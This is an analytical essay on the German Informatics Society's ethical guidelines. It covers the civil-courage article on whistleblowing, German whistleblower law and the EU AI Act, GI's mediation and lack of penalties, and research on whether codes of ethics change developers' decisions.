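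Thiel attributes this to companies still putting profit well ahead of ethics. Apple belonged to the Partnership on AI, whose members promise to work to protect people's privacy, yet its employees listened to users' requests to the voice assistant Siri. According to Thiel, Apple stopped this only under threat of a class action. She wants companies to assess risks from the start, and rejects trial versions of software that helps decide whether someone goes to prison. Marking exams is less serious, but Fresenhagen would also be testing its software on people who could suffer from the software's mistakes.

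She mainly criticizes companies and mentions GI only as an example of a professional association. She counted ways of enforcing guidelines but didn't study how people behaved, so her figures can't show that a code without enforcement has no effect.

In *Gewissensbits*, Class, Ullrich and Trinitis (2022) describe the ethics group's task with the guidelines as starting and encouraging discussion of ethical problems in informatics. They weren't replying to Thiel, but this is a fair answer to part of her criticism, because guidelines meant to make people talk haven't failed just because nobody can enforce them. It helps Mayer less, because her discussion with Heller can change what happens next week only if the management is still willing to listen, and it may not be after a press conference.

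## Whistleblowing, mediation and the absence of penalties

If the university's management won't listen, Martina Mayer can drop the matter or take it further. Article 9 of the 2018 guidelines, "Zivilcourage" (civil courage), covers taking it further.

### Article 9, sentence by sentence

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) begins the article with members' duty to stand up with courage for human dignity, even if laws, contracts or other norms stand in the way or don't explicitly require it.

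The duty covers only human dignity. Bad software doesn't usually violate anyone's dignity, and not every breach of data protection law does either. To decide whether dignity has been violated, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asks, roughly, whether someone has turned a person into a mere object. SuperGrade's marking is probably unfair rather than degrading, so Mayer would find it hard to rely on Article 9.

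The part about laws standing in the way is in tension with Article 3, under which members observe the law. GI doesn't rank one article above the other. In most cases a member can respect both, because speaking against a statute doesn't break it. Contracts are a harder problem, because almost any disclosure of a company's internal affairs breaches a duty of confidentiality.

Hintze summarises the case of Florian Pfaff, a major in the German armed forces who worked on military software. On 7 April 2003 he refused to continue because he could not rule out that his work supported an illegal German role in an illegal war against Iraq. A military court demoted him in February 2004. The Federal Administrative Court acquitted him only 16 months later, in June 2005, citing his freedom of conscience. Pfaff had refused an order, which is different from telling the public about something.

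The second sentence of Article 9 extends the duty to cases where a member's obligations to clients conflict with their responsibility to other affected people. The German word for clients, *Auftraggebende*, means those who commission work, which describes a freelancer's clients better than an employee's employer. But GI writes that the duty "also" applies in these cases, so the first sentence already covers employees.

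In the third sentence, GI adds that this can include public disclosure of wrongdoing "in justified exceptional cases". GI writes "can", so the guidelines don't require members to go public. The word for wrongdoing, *Missstände*, also covers bad conditions that are legal.

GI doesn't specify what justifies an exception. Members have to decide for themselves how serious the wrongdoing must be, how strong the evidence must be, and whether to try the employer or an authority first. The ACM's 2018 code doesn't provide a full test either, but it gives a little more help by putting the steps in order. Under principle 1.2, members must report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and if their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". The ACM also warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

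The German Informatics Society (GI) omits the sentence on public disclosure from its English translation of the guidelines, so members who rely on the translation don't learn about this option. German readers outside GI can find the sentence, word for word, in the Ethical Compass printed by Class and colleagues.

### From encouragement to duty

In the first version, which Capurro and colleagues reprint, the part about GI itself encouraged members to act with civil courage when their duties to an employer or customer conflicted with their responsibility to affected people. It did not mention human dignity, opposing laws or public disclosure. The 2004 article seems to have been much the same. Debora Weber-Wulff, in the handbook by Berleur and colleagues, paraphrases it as encouraging moral courage in conflicts at work or with customers.

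The 1994 guidelines encouraged members to show courage, while the 2018 version states that members do so, even when the law is against them. The 2018 version also dropped the interest in supporting exposed members that GI had declared in the first preamble. In 2008, Weber-Wulff reported that GI still promised to help members who got into trouble for following the guidelines, but the 2018 text contains no such promise.

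By contrast, the ten FIfF values that Class and colleagues reprint include a promise that the organisation itself will warn the public about developments in the field that it considers harmful. GI's Presidium can also issue public statements, which would carry more weight than one employee's, and nobody would lose a job over them. Article 9 doesn't mention this option, but a member could still ask the Presidium for a statement.

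### What German law protects

Germany had no general whistleblowing statute when GI adopted Article 9. Courts decided case by case, weighing an employee's freedom of expression against loyalty to the employer. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the German courts had struck the wrong balance in the case of Brigitte Heinisch, a Berlin nurse whose employer dismissed her after she filed a criminal complaint over the standard of care.

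The Whistleblower Protection Act (*Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*) has been in force since 2 July 2023. It protects people, including freelancers, who report violations they learn of through their work. The act covers only the violations it lists, which include all criminal offences, breaches punishable by a fine if the rule protects health or workers' rights, and breaches in many areas of EU law, such as data protection and product safety. Whistleblowers need sufficient reason to believe that their information is true. Their employer may not punish them for reporting. If it treats them worse after a report and they say the report was the reason, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

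Whistleblowers can choose between an internal office, which employers with at least 50 staff must have, and an external one, usually at the Federal Office of Justice. The act protects public disclosure only if one of these conditions applies:

- The whistleblower first reported to an external office, which took no suitable action or gave no feedback within three months, or six in complicated cases.
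- They had sufficient reason to believe that the violation might pose an immediate or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- They had sufficient reason to fear reprisals if they reported externally, or to believe that evidence might disappear, that the office was colluding with the wrongdoers, or that it was otherwise unlikely to act.

A complaint to the boss does not satisfy the first condition, which requires a report to the external office. An employee who complains internally, gets no answer and then calls a journalist therefore has no protection under the act unless another condition applies.

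The act also largely excludes information about national security and military matters. This is a large gap for informatics, because the profession's debate on ethics in Germany began with nuclear missiles.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the EU whistleblower directive of 2019 to reports of infringements of the AI Act. The Act's bans on certain practices started earlier, on 2 February 2025. The start date of the requirements for high-risk systems is less settled, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as marking exams. A member therefore has to check that a rule already applies before reporting a breach of it, and may also want to ask a lawyer whether the German act's own list includes the AI Act. Data protection has been on that list from the start.

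### One example under both sets of rules

Suppose a GI member develops software for a debt collection agency. The software analyses voices on the telephone. It scores the mood of the agency's staff and alerts them when a debtor sounds frightened, so that they can press for payment at that moment.

The AI Act bans the first function, because employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The developer can report it internally or to the external office, and the employer may not punish her for doing so. If the office does nothing for three months, she can go to a newspaper and keep her protection. GI's Article 9 arguably covers her too, but it doesn't set out this order of steps. If she read only the guidelines and judged her case a justified exception, she might call the newspaper on the first day and lose her protection.

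For the second function, GI asks for more than the law protects. Suppose the debtors have agreed to the analysis and the agency's lawyers find no breach. Using someone's fear to decide when to push harder comes close to treating a person as an object, and under Article 9 it doesn't matter that no law forbids it. The developer has to stand up for the debtors. If her managers ignore her, the guidelines allow her to consider telling the public.

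The AI Act also bans certain systems that exploit people's economic hardship and do them significant harm. If she has sufficient reason to think the software is one of these, the German Whistleblower Protection Act can protect her even if she is wrong, provided she follows the steps for disclosure. But if she announces that the software is legal but degrading, the German act does not cover her disclosure. Her employer could dismiss her, and a labour court would weigh her freedom of expression against her duty of loyalty, much as it would have before 2023.

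She could also invoke Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019, which allows people to reveal a trade secret to expose unlawful conduct or "other misconduct" if this is suited to protecting the general public interest. This could defeat a claim for revealing how the software works, but it wouldn't necessarily save her job.

Although the guidelines include neither step, a member in her position would be wise to see a lawyer before talking to anyone outside the company, and to write down why she thinks a law may have been broken.

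### What GI offers in a conflict

In Article 12, GI encourages its members to be guided by the guidelines in every situation and promises to try to mediate between those involved in a conflict. The article doesn't specify a contact, procedure or deadline.

In the first version, GI defined mediation as negotiation with the help of a neutral third party. Everyone taking part had to accept the solution, which was not legally binding, and the best solutions usually benefited everyone. This suits many disputes at work, such as one between a tester who wants two more weeks and a manager who has promised a date. It suits the case of the voice software much less well, because the debtors have no part in the talks. The developer and the agency might both be satisfied if she moved to another project, but the debtors would be no better off.

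By Weber-Wulff's account, GI's record as a mediator up to 2008 is poor. GI referred members who wanted mediation to the ethics group, but the cases it received were far past any chance of success. The parties were already suing each other and turned to GI because they were frustrated with how long the German courts took. The group was still willing to mediate or to find somebody who could. Weber-Wulff thought it first had to make the option better known, since Germans seldom used mediation at the time. She doesn't give the number of cases, and mediation is normally confidential, so later successes might not have become public.

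GI printed the guidelines in its own journal, but Weber-Wulff reports that many members neither noticed nor used them. Her account is more credible because she was a leading member of the group responsible for the guidelines and had no reason to play down their success.

The 1994 and 2004 versions also promised that GI would make interdisciplinary debates possible and publish the results, build up a collection of cases with commentary, and update the guidelines regularly. According to Weber-Wulff, the 2004 text also committed GI's governing body to using the guidelines as a basis for its decisions. GI left all of these commitments out of Article 12 in 2018, although its bylaws now include the one to update the guidelines.

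GI's case collection differs somewhat from the one it first announced. In 1993 the drafters wanted to collect real ethical conflicts that employees had faced through their work, with comments, so that others in a similar position could consult them. The ethics group's cases are invented and open-ended, which makes them better for teaching and avoids embarrassing anyone's employer. But members can't use them to find out how a similar conflict turned out for somebody else.

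The public debate nearly broke up GI's ethics group. Karl-Heinz Rödiger, who helped create the guidelines, and the philosopher Karsten Weber planned a special issue of *Informatik-Spektrum* in which computer scientists, philosophers and others would discuss ethical questions. Preparations were well advanced, but only one of the papers appeared, in an ordinary issue. Many active members resigned in the quarrel that followed. Weber-Wulff doesn't explain what the quarrel was about or who stopped the special issue. A small group carried on and began writing cases.

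### Why there are no penalties

Some members complained to the ethics group that the guidelines were too weak, because GI could only suggest that an offender leave. Berleur and colleagues quote a harsher view, from an earlier handbook by the same international working group, that a code without a power of sanction has no value in terms of public duty.

Weber-Wulff replies that German law doesn't allow a society to expel a member without announcing and following a proper procedure, and that GI had no "group of elders" to hear complaints. In her view, this is why the articles are guidelines and not a code of ethics. This is a weak defence, because GI could have met the legal requirement by writing a procedure, and many German associations have rules for expelling members.

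GI also once had an honour council (*Ehrenrat*), something like a group of elders, set up under section 11 of its bylaws. The first version of the guidelines was meant to support the council's work. By 2008 the council either no longer existed or could not deal with such complaints. The bylaws that GI's members approved in 2020 have no heading for an honour council, and the eleventh heading is now about amending the bylaws.

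The stronger argument for having no penalties is that GI wanted discussion. Coy describes the aim as practising how to argue about ethical conflicts, and people are unlikely to talk openly about their doubts in front of a body that can punish them. Many of the articles would also be hard to enforce because they use verbs such as "works towards".

Other societies have gone further. Coy points out that ACM members commit themselves to the code when they join. Under principle 4.2, they should also consider reporting breaches to the ACM, which can then take action under an enforcement policy. In the 1990s, a British Computer Society working party studied codes from around the world and found that their wording often made it difficult or impossible to attach penalties. The society therefore rewrote its code of conduct in explicit clauses addressed to the individual, beginning "You shall". It kept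 technical practice in a separate code, to which the disciplinary procedure didn't apply. If GI wanted penalties, it would first have to make the verbs in its own guidelines similarly explicit.

The Australian Computer Society had the most detailed procedure in the 2008 handbook. Complaints were screened, then went to mediation and a hearing, with a possible appeal. The panels included people from outside the society, and penalties ranged from a caution through compulsory retraining to expulsion. Members could not resign to escape a case that had begun. But, as in Germany, people could work in computing without belonging to the society, so for most software developers expulsion would mean losing a magazine and some professional contacts.

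A society can also act without punishing anybody. The Australian society published its decisions, normally without naming the accused, and a Swiss code proposed that the society regularly collect and publish infringements. GI could likewise collect and publish real conflicts once the people involved were no longer identifiable. This would also bring its case collection closer to the 1993 plan.

In *Gute wissenschaftliche Praxis als Teil einer Wissenschaftsethik* (2016), Meixner, of the Technical University of Munich, finds it strange that GI has an ethics group but no ethics commission to make recommendations on specific uses of informatics, as such commissions do in medicine. The 2018 revision did not create one. A commission could have given the developer of the voice software an opinion to show her managers, even without any power over them.

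### Misconduct in research

Members can face a formal procedure only over their research, and GI doesn't run it. In its guideline on good scientific practice, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2023) commits itself to the rules of the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of research, and makes them binding on its employees. The guideline doesn't set up an office for complaints or provide for penalties. Someone who suspects a GI member of inventing data should go to the ombudsperson at that member's university.

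Universities can impose serious penalties. Weber-Wulff mentions that the University of Tübingen revoked a doctorate for blatant plagiarism. But university procedures deal mainly with misconduct such as false data and stolen authorship. Meixner objects that such rules leave out the risks of the research itself, so a scientist could follow all of them while developing a tool for total surveillance. GI's Article 8 asks researchers to discuss the effects of their work, but a university ombudsperson is unlikely to pursue someone for failing to do so.

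### Does reading a code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories, each with an ethical decision to make. They told one group explicitly to consider the ACM's code and found no effect on its answers compared with those of a control group.

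With 168 participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody risked a job. This probably gives more reason to doubt that codes work, because a code that doesn't change answers on a questionnaire is unlikely to have more effect when a manager is waiting for the software.

Evidence also suggests that enforcement matters. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined over 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. Once they took other features of the organisation into account, merely having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. These were mostly codes that employers could back with dismissal. A professional society has no comparable threat, so the finding doesn't show that GI would achieve much by expelling members.

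No comparable experiment with GI's guidelines seems to exist. The ACM result makes it doubtful that developers would decide differently just because GI had sent them its twelve articles. But that experiment didn't test the ethics group's method of discussing cases together. To test it, researchers could give the same cases to people working alone and to small groups, with and without the guidelines, and compare their decisions.
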